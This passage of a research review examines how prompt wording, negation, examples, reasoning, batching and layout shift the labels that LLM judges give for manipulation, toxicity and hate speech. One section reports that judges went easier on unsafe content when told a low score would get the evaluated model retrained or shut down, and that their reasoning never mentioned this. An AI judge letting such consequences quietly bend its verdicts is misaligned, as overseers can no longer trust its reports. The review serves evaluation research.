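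A judge's lean towards "yes" raises the flag rate when the question is "Is it manipulative?", because a "yes" flags the message, and lowers it when the question is "Is it non-manipulative?", because a "no" flags it. A lean towards "no" does the reverse. The following example uses invented figures for a judge that leans towards "yes", applied to 1,000 messages.

| Answers to "manipulative?" and "non-manipulative?" | Messages | Flagged by the positive form | Flagged by the negative form |
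|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, no | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| No, yes | 720 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes, yes | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| No, no | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Flag rate | | 26% | 22% |

Had the judge split its 80 contradictory cases evenly between "yes, yes" and "no, no", both forms would have given a flag rate of 24%. Its lean raises the rate by two points under the positive form and lowers it by two under the negative form. For a judge that leans towards "no", the two rates would be the other way round. In general:

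flag rate (positive form) − flag rate (negative form) = share of "yes, yes" − share of "no, no" = 2 × lean

The same arithmetic applied to Hwang and colleagues' results gives a gap of almost 5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the four tasks. For Qwen 2.5 3B it gives about 36 points in the opposite direction.

Labels can be unreliable even when the gap is small. Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on about two-thirds of the texts but had almost no overall lean, because its double "yes" and double "no" answers nearly cancelled out. A manipulation judge like this could have similar flag rates under both forms while flagging largely different messages.

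All four Llama models leaned towards "yes", though the smallest did so only negligibly, and all four OpenAI models leaned towards "no". The Qwen models were mixed. Hwang and colleagues see these as tendencies of model families, perhaps caused by differences in training. The larger models lean by only one to three points, and the lean also depends on the task. Judges answered "yes" more often than their overall lean would predict on toxicity and grammar questions, and less often on truthfulness and jailbreak questions. Knowing that a judge is a Llama model is therefore not enough to predict which way it will lean on manipulation.

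A judge can also give contradictory answers to a question and its negation because it misreads one of them. Qwen 2.5 14B did this on 70.9% of toxicity items, compared with 5.7% for the 7B version and 8.3% for the 32B version. One plausible explanation is that it often answered the "non-toxic" question as if it were the "toxic" one. Better wording or a clearer answer format might fix such an error without changing the judge's standard for toxicity.

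A researcher can create a similar problem when scoring the answers. An earlier version of *JudgeSense*, since withdrawn, included a reversed factuality question that asked whether a response contained errors. The scoring treated "yes" as the same verdict under every wording, so a judge that answered both questions correctly appeared to contradict itself. The apparent flip rate was nearly identical for every judge, which suggested a fault in the template. The researchers removed reversed questions from the current version, so its results don't show how negation affects judges. Hwang and colleagues avoided the scoring error because they expected opposite answers to reversed questions.

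The judge's written rationale does not reliably reveal a contradiction. In one jailbreak example, GPT-5 judged a response about designing a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. Under one form of the question, its rationale was that the response gave usable guidance because it outlined specific design elements. Under the other form, its rationale was that the same response avoided usable guidance because it was generic and lacked concrete steps. Someone who read either rationale alone would probably find it reasonable.

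### A sentence about context or consequences

Gupta (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told three judges that the model being evaluated would be retrained or shut down if it scored low. This lowered their detection of unsafe content by up to 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of 30%. A sentence that presented deployment as a reward also made judges more lenient. The judges' step-by-step reasoning never mentioned the consequences.

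This could affect persuasion studies run before a model's release. A judge prompt might include the background detail that the labels will help decide whether the chatbot is released. This detail doesn't change the definition of manipulation, but it might still lower the flag rate.

Other added sentences have weaker effects. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) asked five open models to rate how offensive a text was, 100 times under each version of the prompt. It then measured how far each version's distribution of ratings was from the distribution under a basic prompt, with zero meaning the two were identical. Telling the model to trust its answer, be careful or respond quickly produced distances between 0.04 and 0.11. Warning it that the text might contain offensive words produced distances between 0.10 and 0.23 in four of the five models.

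These distances do not show whether the ratings became harsher or milder. The warning about offensive content mattered more than the general request for care, perhaps because it indicated what the model was likely to find. By the same reasoning, adding "the following messages may contain manipulation" to a judge's prompt is riskier than adding "read carefully".

### Studies that reworded a different text

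Two well-known lines of work that seem relevant here reworded something other than the judge's prompt. One is from RAND, an American research organisation that publishes software for stress-testing judges. One of the software's test datasets, PERSUADE, consists of argumentative essays by school students, which the judge scores from 1 to 6 for writing quality (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026, *Judge Reliability Harness*). It has no labels for persuasion tactics. The software paraphrases the essay and leaves the judge's instructions unchanged.

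On average, the four judges gave the expected score to 60% of the paraphrased essays, but to only 37.5% of the essays in a separate test that used unaltered copies. The misses therefore cannot be attributed to paraphrasing. Each test used only ten essays, and the paper is inconsistent about the lowest paraphrase score on this dataset, giving 40% in the main text and 50% in the appendix.

A larger test of reworded material found no clear effect. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), judges searched 285 records for the step at which an agent's reasoning went wrong. Rewriting that step changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4, both well within the margin of error. These tests help assess whether a persuader could escape a label by rephrasing its message, but they do not show how judges respond when the researcher rephrases the question.

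Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from crude scoring of the models' answers. If a scoring program expects "50 years", a model that answers "fifty years" loses marks even though it is right. A reworded prompt may change only how the model phrases its answer, but the program records a drop in performance.

One study gave seven models 12 versions of the prompts for six benchmarks and compared automatic scoring with scoring by a language-model judge. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the prompts was 28 percentage points with automatic scoring but only 0.5 with the judge. The judge also made the ranking of four open models much more consistent, raising the average correlation between the rankings from different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92.

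This is a strong result about the models that answered the questions, whose prompts Hua and colleagues varied. They kept the judge's instructions the same within each benchmark and adjusted them slightly between benchmarks. They also tried a second judge model on the science questions and got nearly the same scores, but this changed the judge, not the wording of its instructions. Their judge also had a correct answer to compare with each response, whereas a manipulation judge has no such answer and has to apply a contested concept.

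Part of the objection applies here. If a reworded prompt makes a judge reply "somewhat manipulative" when the program accepts only "yes" or "no", the program may record a changed label even though the judge's assessment has not changed. This cannot explain much of the evidence above. Hwang and colleagues counted only pairs in which they could read both answers. *JudgeSense* counted unreadable answers as disagreement, but on factuality such answers made up at most 1% of replies for 22 of the 25 judges.

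In Hua and colleagues' data, better scoring removes much of the apparent effect of wording on the tested models, but not all of it. Human readers checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some prompts and wrong under others.

### Human annotators given the same rewordings

People also react to how an instruction is worded, so a judge that does the same is not necessarily worse than the human readers it replaces. Li and colleagues gave people in the United States ten versions of the instructions for rating offensiveness and for naming emotions. Ten people labelled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task.

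The average distance from the basic instruction was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models. This is weak evidence that people were more sensitive to wording, because ten human labels per text are much noisier than 100 model labels. The standard deviation of the distance across versions is a better comparison. It was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for the models, so which version they saw made much less difference for people.

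People's ratings of offensiveness changed significantly when the new version altered the available labels or their order, added definitions or asked for a confidence score, but not when it capitalized a label, misspelled one or asked people to be careful. Their ratings of emotions, however, did change significantly with misspelled labels and the request to be careful. The only simple synonym change tested on people replaced a conjunction, which barely affected the models either. The study therefore does not show how people would respond to a fully reworded question.

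Subasic and colleagues tested full paraphrases on people. Ten freelancers labelled 650 items under the same prompts that the judges had received, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.80, against an average of 0.40 for the judges. The true gap may be smaller, because the paper describes the human figures as normalised to a range from 0 to 1, while kappa can run from −1 to 1. If the human figures were linearly rescaled from that range and the judges' figures were not, 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60, and the gap is 0.20 rather than 0.40. Subasic and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement between human annotators from 0.81 to 0.72.

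The human labels used to validate a manipulation judge depend partly on the annotators' instructions. Li and colleagues found that models and people tended to agree more closely when both received the same wording. If a judge and its human annotators worked from different wordings, some of their disagreement may come from that difference rather than the judge's ability.

### Newer models

Paraphrasing the prompt changes some recent judges' labels very little. In *JudgeSense*, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only 1.6 points of agreement on factuality, while an older Gemini Flash model lost 10. But Llama 4 Scout lost 10.2 points, more than twice as much as the older Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models were not reliably more consistent either. Qwen 3 32B lost about as much on factuality as Qwen 3 14B. The researchers draw no conclusion about newer models in general, because the models also differ in size and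 training. They tested no OpenAI models and dropped three flagship models because of the cost.

Subasic and colleagues measured how closely GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o agreed with each other. Two models can agree closely and still both change their verdicts when the prompt is reworded, so this comparison does not show whether GPT-5.1's verdicts are stable under rewording.

In Weng and colleagues' tests, equivalent rewrites of the safety policy changed GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts no more often than rerunning the same prompt did. Although 31% of its verdict changes came from equivalent rewrites on cases that were clear to human readers, random variation between runs could therefore account for these. For a judge like this, repeating the same prompt may reveal as much instability as paraphrasing it, at least when the task is to apply a written safety policy.

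## Worked examples and reasoning instructions in the prompt

Researchers often try to improve a judge by adding worked examples to its prompt or telling it to reason before it answers. Both can move the judge's decision threshold without changing the definition or the question. Worked examples show the judge how little is enough for a "yes" and what should still get a "no". When a judge reasons first, the considerations it writes down affect the probabilities of "yes" and "no". For example, if it mentions a possible hidden motive, it may answer "yes" for a message that would otherwise have received a "no".

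### Four prompt styles on the same dialogues

The most direct evidence on manipulation comes from *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on film dialogues from MentalManip. The results show that the threshold for labelling a dialogue as manipulation can move, but both models are several generations old, so the results don't show how far it would move in a current judge.

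The first prompt contained only the question. The second added three randomly chosen examples, two manipulative and one not. The third included an instruction to think step by step, and the fourth combined reasoning with examples in which two students had written out the reasoning steps.

Yang and colleagues give precision and recall but no flag rate. It can be derived, because the number of correct flags equals both the manipulative dialogues times recall and the flagged dialogues times precision. Therefore:

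flag rate = true prevalence × recall / precision

For the earlier example of 100 manipulative messages in 1,000, this gives 10% × 0.80 / 0.667 = 12%, which matches the 120 flags.

True prevalence here means the share of dialogues that human annotators labelled manipulative. Wang and colleagues had unanimous labels for 2,915 dialogues, of which 2,016 (69%) were manipulative. In their test portion, 399 of 583 dialogues (68.4%) were manipulative. In six of the eight rows below, the precision, recall and accuracy together imply a prevalence of about 68%, so those tests probably used the same 583 dialogues.

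| Judge | Prompt | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Recall / precision | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Question only | 0.750 | 0.827 | 0.693 | 1.10 | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | Examples | 0.789 | 0.769 | 0.702 | 0.97 | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | Reasoning | 0.725 | 0.951 | 0.721 | 1.31 | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | Examples with reasoning | 0.714 | 0.909 | 0.722 | 1.27 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | Question only | 0.741 | 0.952 | 0.739 | 1.28 | 88% |
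| GPT-4o | Examples | 0.749 | 0.980 | 0.762 | 1.31 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning | 0.729 | 0.950 | 0.724 | 1.30 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | Examples with reasoning | 0.769 | 0.909 | 0.778 | 1.18 | 72% |

GPT-3.5 flagged 67% of the dialogues when the prompt included worked examples and 90% when the prompt asked it to reason. Its accuracy differed by only two points between these prompts, and all four of its accuracy scores lie between 0.69 and 0.72. Accuracy changed little because new false flags offset new correct ones. Compared with the bare question, the reasoning prompt led GPT-3.5 to catch roughly 50 more manipulative dialogues and to flag roughly 35 more harmless ones.

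GPT-4o's flag rate stayed within two points across the first three prompts. It flagged 88% of the dialogues without examples, which left little room for an increase, and adding examples did not lower the rate.

The two rows for examples with reasoning are not comparable with the others. Their figures are consistent with a set of only 36 dialogues, 22 of them manipulative, so the flag rates shown are based on that set's prevalence of 61%. Yang and colleagues rank the prompt with examples and reasoning as the most accurate, but for GPT-4o its lead over plain examples is less than one dialogue out of 36.

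The multipliers in the table are also specific to this dataset. In a set of mostly harmless messages, the same judge would overstate the rate by a larger factor.

### What judges take from examples

Examples raise some judges' flag rates and lower others'. Wang and colleagues also used two manipulative examples and one harmless one. GPT-4 Turbo's flag rate rose from 59% to 68%, while Llama-2-13B's fell from 98% to either 85% or 94% (the paper gives two inconsistent sets of figures). Both rates moved towards the true rate of 68%, as did GPT-3.5's, which had started above it.

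With examples, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 394 dialogues as manipulative, close to the true number of 399. But 78 of those flags were false and it missed 83 manipulative dialogues, so it mislabelled more than a quarter of the set.

It is also unclear whether the judges learned what the annotators counted as manipulation or only that about two-thirds of the answers should be "yes", which was true of both the examples and the dataset. Another experiment gives some support to the second explanation. Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, also tested GPT-4 Turbo on MentalManip dialogues, but with one manipulative example and two harmless ones. Its flag rate rose only from 58.7% to 59.3%. However, the two teams drew different examples at random, so the content of the examples could also explain the difference.

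In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) directly varied the balance of examples, though for a label other than manipulation. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, decided whether a generated answer to a question about a video matched the correct answer. With four examples in the prompt, it judged the same 200 answers from each of two datasets.

| Examples in the prompt | Accepted, first dataset | Accepted, second dataset |
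|---|---|---|
| One "yes", three "no" | 58% | 64% |
| Two "yes", two "no" (two sets) | 55% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66% |
| Three "yes", one "no" | 86% | 83% |
| Human readers | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Only the set with mostly "yes" examples changed the acceptance rate much. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards "yes" and that the "no" examples only cancelled this out. Their data show little sign of such a bias, because with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as the human readers did. They tested only one set with mostly "yes" examples, and it also had a different mix of question types. They argue that the mix affects the acceptance rate too little to explain such a large jump.

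If manipulation judges react in the same way, the risk is considerable, because a researcher who collects examples of guilt trips and false deadlines will naturally end up with more "yes" than "no" examples.

The choice of examples also matters. When Ahmad and colleagues used a single example, the acceptance rate on the first dataset ranged from 53% to 71% across five draws. Some of that spread comes from the answers, because the model that wrote them also saw the example. The researchers kept the order of the examples fixed because earlier research on older models found that order alone could change accuracy by up to 30 points. Nobody appears to have tested the order of examples for a manipulation judge.

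Examples can also override the written definition. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts into categories, using the most similar texts from a labelled collection as examples. They then swapped two labels, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", in the examples but not in the definitions. For Mistral-7B on reports of political violence, the weighted F1 score fell from 0.774 to 0.455. With the swapped examples and no definitions, it was 0.407, so the correct definitions offset only a small part of the drop.

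When Mishra and colleagues swapped the labels in the definitions but left the old examples unchanged, Mistral scored 0.370 against the new definitions. Relabelling the examples to match raised the score to 0.739. A team that tightens its definition of manipulation but keeps its old examples may therefore still be measuring something close to the old concept.

When the judge has to name specific tactics, examples seem to reduce the number of labels. Wang and colleagues gave models definitions of eleven techniques and asked which ones appeared in dialogues known to be manipulative. Without examples, GPT-4 Turbo named about 2.0 times as many techniques as the annotators had, based on the ratio of recall to precision. With two examples, this fell to 1.4 times, and for Llama-2-13B it fell from 2.6 to 0.9. The examples may have shown the models how many techniques a typical answer contains. If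 one cue is enough for a text to count as manipulative, as in the DeepMind study, surplus cues would raise the flag rate.

### Reasoning for and against a label

On MentalManip, step-by-step reasoning raised the flag rate of every model tested, by 14 points for GPT-3.5, four for GPT-4 Turbo (in the experiment by Ma and colleagues) and one for GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues read a sample of GPT-4o's reasoning to find out why it flagged harmless dialogues. It treated informal or fragmented speech, ordinary conflict and vague replies as signs of manipulation, and a judge that looks for these features can find them in almost any conversation.

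In Ma and colleagues' intent-aware prompting, the model first read the whole dialogue and summarised what each of the two speakers intended. It then received the dialogue again with both summaries and decided whether the dialogue contained manipulation. The published figures imply 605 manipulative dialogues out of 875.

| Prompt | Missed | Falsely flagged | Precision | Recall | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
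| Question only | 187 | 96 | 0.813 | 0.691 | 59% |
| Examples | 180 | 94 | 0.819 | 0.702 | 59% |
| Reasoning | 159 | 101 | 0.815 | 0.737 | 63% |
| Intent summaries | 130 | 110 | 0.812 | 0.785 | 67% |

Precision hardly changed, so the extra flags were about as reliable as the earlier ones. But the share of harmless dialogues that the judge flagged rose from 36% to 41%. Ma and colleagues accept the additional false alarms because they want to detect psychological abuse early, where a miss is worse than a false alarm. This reason for preferring false alarms to misses doesn't apply to a study that compares the flag rates of two chatbots.

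They also checked the summaries for 50 dialogues and found that 82% correctly identified the manipulator. All 50 dialogues were manipulative, so the check does not measure how often the model attributes bad motives to speakers in harmless dialogues.

Reasoning can also lead a judge to drop a label. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models mark passages in texts. Their study included propaganda techniques, but they compared prompts only on finding errors in 84 short texts generated from data, such as weather forecasts and football reports.

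| Prompt | Llama 3.3, labels per text | DeepSeek-R1, labels per text |
|---|---|---|
| Base prompt with detailed guidelines | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Base prompt and five examples | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Base prompt and reasoning | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Base prompt without the detailed guidelines | 3.4 | 1.6 |

When instructed to reason, Llama 3.3 produced a third as many labels, because it tended to drop an error once it had found an argument against labeling it. Its agreement with the human labels also fell, from an F1 of 0.20 to 0.09. The instruction had little effect on DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering anyway. Many current models also reason by default, so for them the amount of reasoning may matter more than an instruction to reason.

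Reasoning can also lower toxicity estimates. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), models from the Qwen3 and GPT-5.4 families estimated what share of non-binary annotators would call a comment toxic. Models that reasoned tended to apply their own standard of toxicity instead of estimating how the group would respond. This increased the error for models whose estimates were already too low. The finding comes from a preliminary reading of reasoning traces, but it fits the other results, which suggest that whether reasoning improves a rate depends on whether the judge started above or below the true rate.

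Reasoning may also make doubtful cases look certain. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) interrupted small models after each token of their reasoning and measured how likely they were to give a positive label at that point, for either unsafe content or hallucination (invented information). In false positives, this probability rose steadily to near certainty. Some rise is expected, because false positives are by definition cases that ended in a "yes", so the near-certainty is more informative. If a manipulation judge behaves in the same way, its probability after reasoning will not show which messages were borderline, and raising the cut-off will remove few of the false flags.

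### Giving the judge an honest alternative

A worked example shows the judge how to label a different message. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) instead gave the judge a more honest version of the answer it was assessing. The model that wrote the original answer also wrote this version, with its internal activations shifted in a direction that promotes honesty. The judge scored both from 0 to 10, but only the original's score counted.

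The small model Gemma 2 2B answered each question twice, once normally and once under instructions to manipulate the user, for example by inventing scarcity or implying false credentials. The measure was AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen manipulative answer a higher manipulation score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

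| What the judge saw | AUROC, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.846 |
| The answer and a second random attempt | 0.778 |
| The answer and one written after a request for honesty | 0.876 |
| The answer and the honesty-shifted alternative | 0.911 |

The second row shows that not every comparison text helps. Even a good one does not help every judge. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest judge tested, fell from 0.813 to 0.730. GPT-4.1 got worse at detecting flattery in feedback on poems, dropping from 0.957 to 0.907, apparently because the flattery was already obvious without a comparison.

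The results may somewhat overstate how well the method works. Eshuijs and colleagues dropped four of 13 categories of manipulation after GPT-4.1 failed to distinguish the two answers consistently in side-by-side comparisons, so the remaining categories are ones where comparison works well for that model. Human ratings were also weak in the dropped categories, which suggests that many of those pairs did differ too little.

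AUROC does not depend on the decision threshold. If the honest alternative led the judge to add two points to every score, AUROC would stay the same, but more scores would pass a fixed cut-off of five. The method can therefore improve the ranking of messages and still shift the flag rate in either direction.

### Thresholds in newer judges

More recent models still apply different thresholds for manipulation. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) reports how well judges detected several kinds of hidden intention in model outputs. Its figures imply that about half of the test cases in each category were positive, so an accurate judge would flag about 50% of them.

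| Type of manipulation | Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Implied flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | GPT-4.1 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 62% |
| Commercial | GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 77% |
| Commercial | o3 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 25% |
| Political | GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 94% |
| Political | GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 52% |
| Political | o3 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 64% |
| Emotional | GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 52% |
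| Emotional | GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 48% |
| Emotional | o3 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 42% |

The judges' results are most similar on emotional manipulation and differ widely on commercial and political manipulation. This comparison varies the model and not the prompt, so it does not show how examples or reasoning instructions would affect these judges. Still, one adjustment is unlikely to suit every category, because the reasoning model o3 misses most commercial manipulation but flags about a third of the harmless political cases. Examples that made it readier to answer "yes" would help it catch more commercial manipulation but would probably also make it flag more harmless political cases.

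## Label order, grouping and rating scales

Two teams using the same definition, question and examples could still lay out the task differently. One might send the judge a single message at a time and ask for a yes or no, while the other might send messages in batches, ask about deception before manipulation and request a score from 1 to 5. These choices can change the labels. Nobody appears to have varied the layout for a manipulation judge, so the evidence comes from studies of offensive language, hate speech, toxicity, sentiment and text quality.

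### Twelve layouts for the same tweets

The most thorough test is the experiment by Reiter and colleagues on offensive language and hate speech. They combined three choices:

- whether the judge labelled the two categories in separate prompts, together with offensive language first, or together with hate speech first
- whether it saw one tweet at a time or six
- whether it gave labels alone or added a confidence score from 0 to 100%

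Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets three times under each of the 12 designs, producing about 756,000 labels per category. The wording stayed constant, so the experiment does not measure the effect of wording.

Median agreement fell from 0.91 between repeated runs to 0.76 between designs. Little of this drop comes from random variation, because the between-design figure compares majority labels over three runs. Llama 4's labels were the most consistent across repeated runs, with an average agreement of 0.97, but their average agreement across designs was only 0.77.

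The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. Much of that range comes from the choice of model. On average across the designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%. The next table shows how three layout choices changed each model's rates, in percentage points.

| Judge | Six tweets at once: offensive language | Six tweets at once: hate speech | Both labels together, offensive language first: hate speech | Confidence request: hate speech |
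|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.1 | +3.6 | +1.4 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −4.5 | −3.3 | −5.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −5.5 | +8.8 | +11.7 | +1.3 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +0.3 | −2.2 | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −20.0 | +11.0 | −1.4 | −12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −5.3 | −4.2 | +4.9 | +1.0 |
| Llama 4 | −5.9 | −0.8 | +7.5 | +2.7 |

Batching lowered the offensive-language rate by an average of 5.9 points, or 3.5 points if Llama 3.1 8B is excluded. For hate speech, batching raised the rate in three models and lowered it in four, so a correction based on one judge could make another judge's rate worse.

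The order of the two questions mattered most for Mistral Large 3. The share of tweets it labelled as hate speech was 11.3 percentage points higher when the question about offensive language came first. One possible reason is that a judge is more likely to call a tweet hateful after calling it offensive. Something similar could happen if a manipulation judge first has to decide whether a message is deceptive.

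### How much uncertainty the layout adds

Reiter and colleagues use the term instrument uncertainty for variation that comes from the choice of model and task design. To measure it, they calculated the share of positive labels for every combination of model, design and run, which gave 252 rates per category. They then split each rate into parts:

rate = overall average + model + design + model-specific effect of the design + run

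The standard deviation of each part measures how far that source typically moves the rate. The researchers compared these standard deviations with sampling error, which arises because the 3,000 tweets are only a sample of all tweets. The design effect, a term from survey statistics, is the total variance divided by the sampling variance. A value of 1 would mean the judge's set-up adds no uncertainty. In the table, each row adds a source to the ones above it, and the standard deviations are in percentage points.

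| Source added | Offensive language: standard deviation | Offensive language: design effect so far | Hate speech: standard deviation | Hate speech: design effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| Repeated runs | 0.36 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| Task design, including model-specific effects | 5.60 | 57.7 | 5.72 | 45.5 |
| Choice of model | 3.25 | 76.7 | 6.93 | 110.6 |

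For offensive language, the last figure comes from adding the squares of the four standard deviations and dividing by the first square:

(0.75² + 0.36² + 5.60² + 3.25²) / 0.75² ≈ 76

The small difference from 76.7 is due to rounding. Both final design effects, 76.7 and 110.6, include the choice of model as well as the layout. The third row is more useful to a team that has already chosen a model.

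The 95% margin around the offensive-language rate is 1.5 points either way with sampling error alone and 12.8 points with all four sources of error. For hate speech, it grows from 1.7 to 17.7 points. The 3,000 tweets therefore give about as precise an estimate of the offensive-language rate as 39 tweets would if sampling were the only source of error (3,000 / 76.7).

Other studies cannot reuse these figures, because the design effect grows with the number of messages. A larger sample reduces sampling error but not the effect of the layout. With 30,000 tweets and the same instrument uncertainty, the design effect for offensive language would be roughly 750.

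The design effect also depends on which models are in the pool. One small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, seems to account for about two-thirds of the variance between designs for offensive language and about half for hate speech. This estimate comes from adding up the average effects of the three layout choices for every model in the table of effects by model. A pool of stronger models would probably give smaller design effects, though still far above 1. The pool contained no Claude or Gemini models.

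### People given different layouts

Human labels also change with the layout. Reiter and colleagues reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets from an earlier study that used five versions of the task. Across versions, the standard deviation of the rate was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. The human annotators were not asked for their confidence, so the fairest comparison uses the six designs in which the models weren't asked either. Their standard deviations were 4.6 and 5.1 points, or 1.4 and 1.9 times the human figures.

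The five human versions did not match the six model designs, so some of the gap may come from the layouts each group received. The human design effects, 13 to 15, are more comparable to the design effects before model choice, 57.7 and 45.5, than to 76.7 and 110.6, which include differences between seven models. The 57.7 and 45.5 figures still include the designs with a confidence request.

The layout could shift human and model labels in opposite directions. Labelling both categories together lowered the rate at which people labelled text offensive by 6.0 points, while the models' rate rose by 2.7 points when they labelled offensive language first. A pilot with human readers therefore can't show how a layout will affect a model's labels.

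### Asking the judge how confident it is

Asking a model for a confidence score can change its labels, which complicates using the scores to find fragile labels. In the same experiment, the request raised the offensive-language rate by 2.3 points on average and lowered the hate-speech rate by 1.0. Layout also affected the scores: when the models were given six tweets at once, their average confidence in the offensive-language labels fell by 6.6 points.

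Reiter and colleagues conclude that a model's stated confidence does not show whether a label would stay the same under a different design. Stated confidence in offensive-language labels averaged about 90% for both GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, yet the majority label changed across designs for 27% of tweets with GPT-4o-mini and 23% with Llama.

Their detailed results are more favourable to confidence scores than this conclusion suggests. Stated confidence differed from actual agreement by an average of 5 to 6 points when compared with another design, and 7 to 10 points when compared with another run of the same design. Low confidence also helped identify the tweets whose labels changed, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.93 depending on the model and category, where 0.5 is guessing. GPT-5.4 reached 0.93 for both categories.

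For some judges, confidence helps identify which messages need a second look. It does not show whether a new layout would raise or lower the flag rate, or by how much, because a low-confidence label can change in either direction.

### Several messages in one prompt

Batching saves money because the instructions are sent only once per batch. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) recommends it after testing eight models on 3,962 tweets about content moderation. The labels were relevance, topic, stance and whether the tweet presented moderation as a problem or a solution. Six of the eight models lost less than two points of accuracy when the batch size rose from one to 100. Coding ten variables per prompt instead of one lowered accuracy by no more than 2.2 points for seven of the eight.

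Accuracy can stay the same while many labels change. For example, a new layout could change 100 labels out of 1,000, making 50 correct ones wrong and 50 wrong ones correct. Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets only once, so they could not tell how a label depends on the other tweets in its batch.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested whether a model's decision about an item depends on the other items in its batch. Five small open models judged 2,000 items for each of three tasks, including whether a social-media comment was harmful and whether a student's short answer was correct. The researchers then sorted the same items into new random batches of 25. On those two tasks, the new batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions, 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than rewording the instruction or renaming the items did. The models still ranked the items almost as well as when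 they judged each one alone. In four larger models, new batches changed 6% to 15% of decisions.

In one example, a model marked a student's answer correct with 97% probability when it saw the answer alone. Across three random batches, it marked the same answer partly correct twice and correct once.

When a judge labels a batch of 25 messages, the other 24 messages and its own first eleven verdicts affect its verdict on the twelfth. Xie and Alanwar tested these two influences separately. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the other messages changed 9% to 26%.

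They also explain why a small influence on scores has a large influence on labels. Suppose each message has a hidden score, the judge flags the top half, and the batch accounts for a small share D of the variance in scores. The share of decisions that differ between two batches is then approximately:

share of flips ≈ √(2D) / π

If the judge flags half of the messages and the batch accounts for 1% of the variance, 4.5% of decisions flip. This share grows with the square root of D, so dividing D by four only halves it. If the judge flags only 10% of messages, fewer lie near the cut-off, and the same 1% of variance flips about 2% of decisions, or one for every five messages flagged.

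Batching can also change verdicts systematically. In the two harder tasks, even the majority verdict over 15 random batches differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8% to 18% of cases. Manipulation is probably closer to the harm task than to most of the tweet labels that Pipal and colleagues used, so their accuracy results only weakly support batching for a manipulation judge. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time and saving money by caching the shared instructions.

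### The order of options and criteria

The order in which a prompt lists possible answers can also affect the result. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, asked ten models to rate the sentiment of 200 sentences from film reviews. In one version, 1 meant "very negative" and 5 meant "very positive". The other version reversed the numbers, both in the list and in the worked examples. After the researchers converted the answers back to the same scale, the share of labels that had changed ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 19.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick.

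In those runs, the models always gave their most likely answer. With random sampling, the reversal changed significantly more labels than rerunning the same prompt did in six of the ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave identical labels in both runs of the same prompt but changed 10.5% of them after the reversal. However, the reversal changes both the meaning of each number and its place in the list, so a judge that associates 5 with "good" might err even if the order had no effect.

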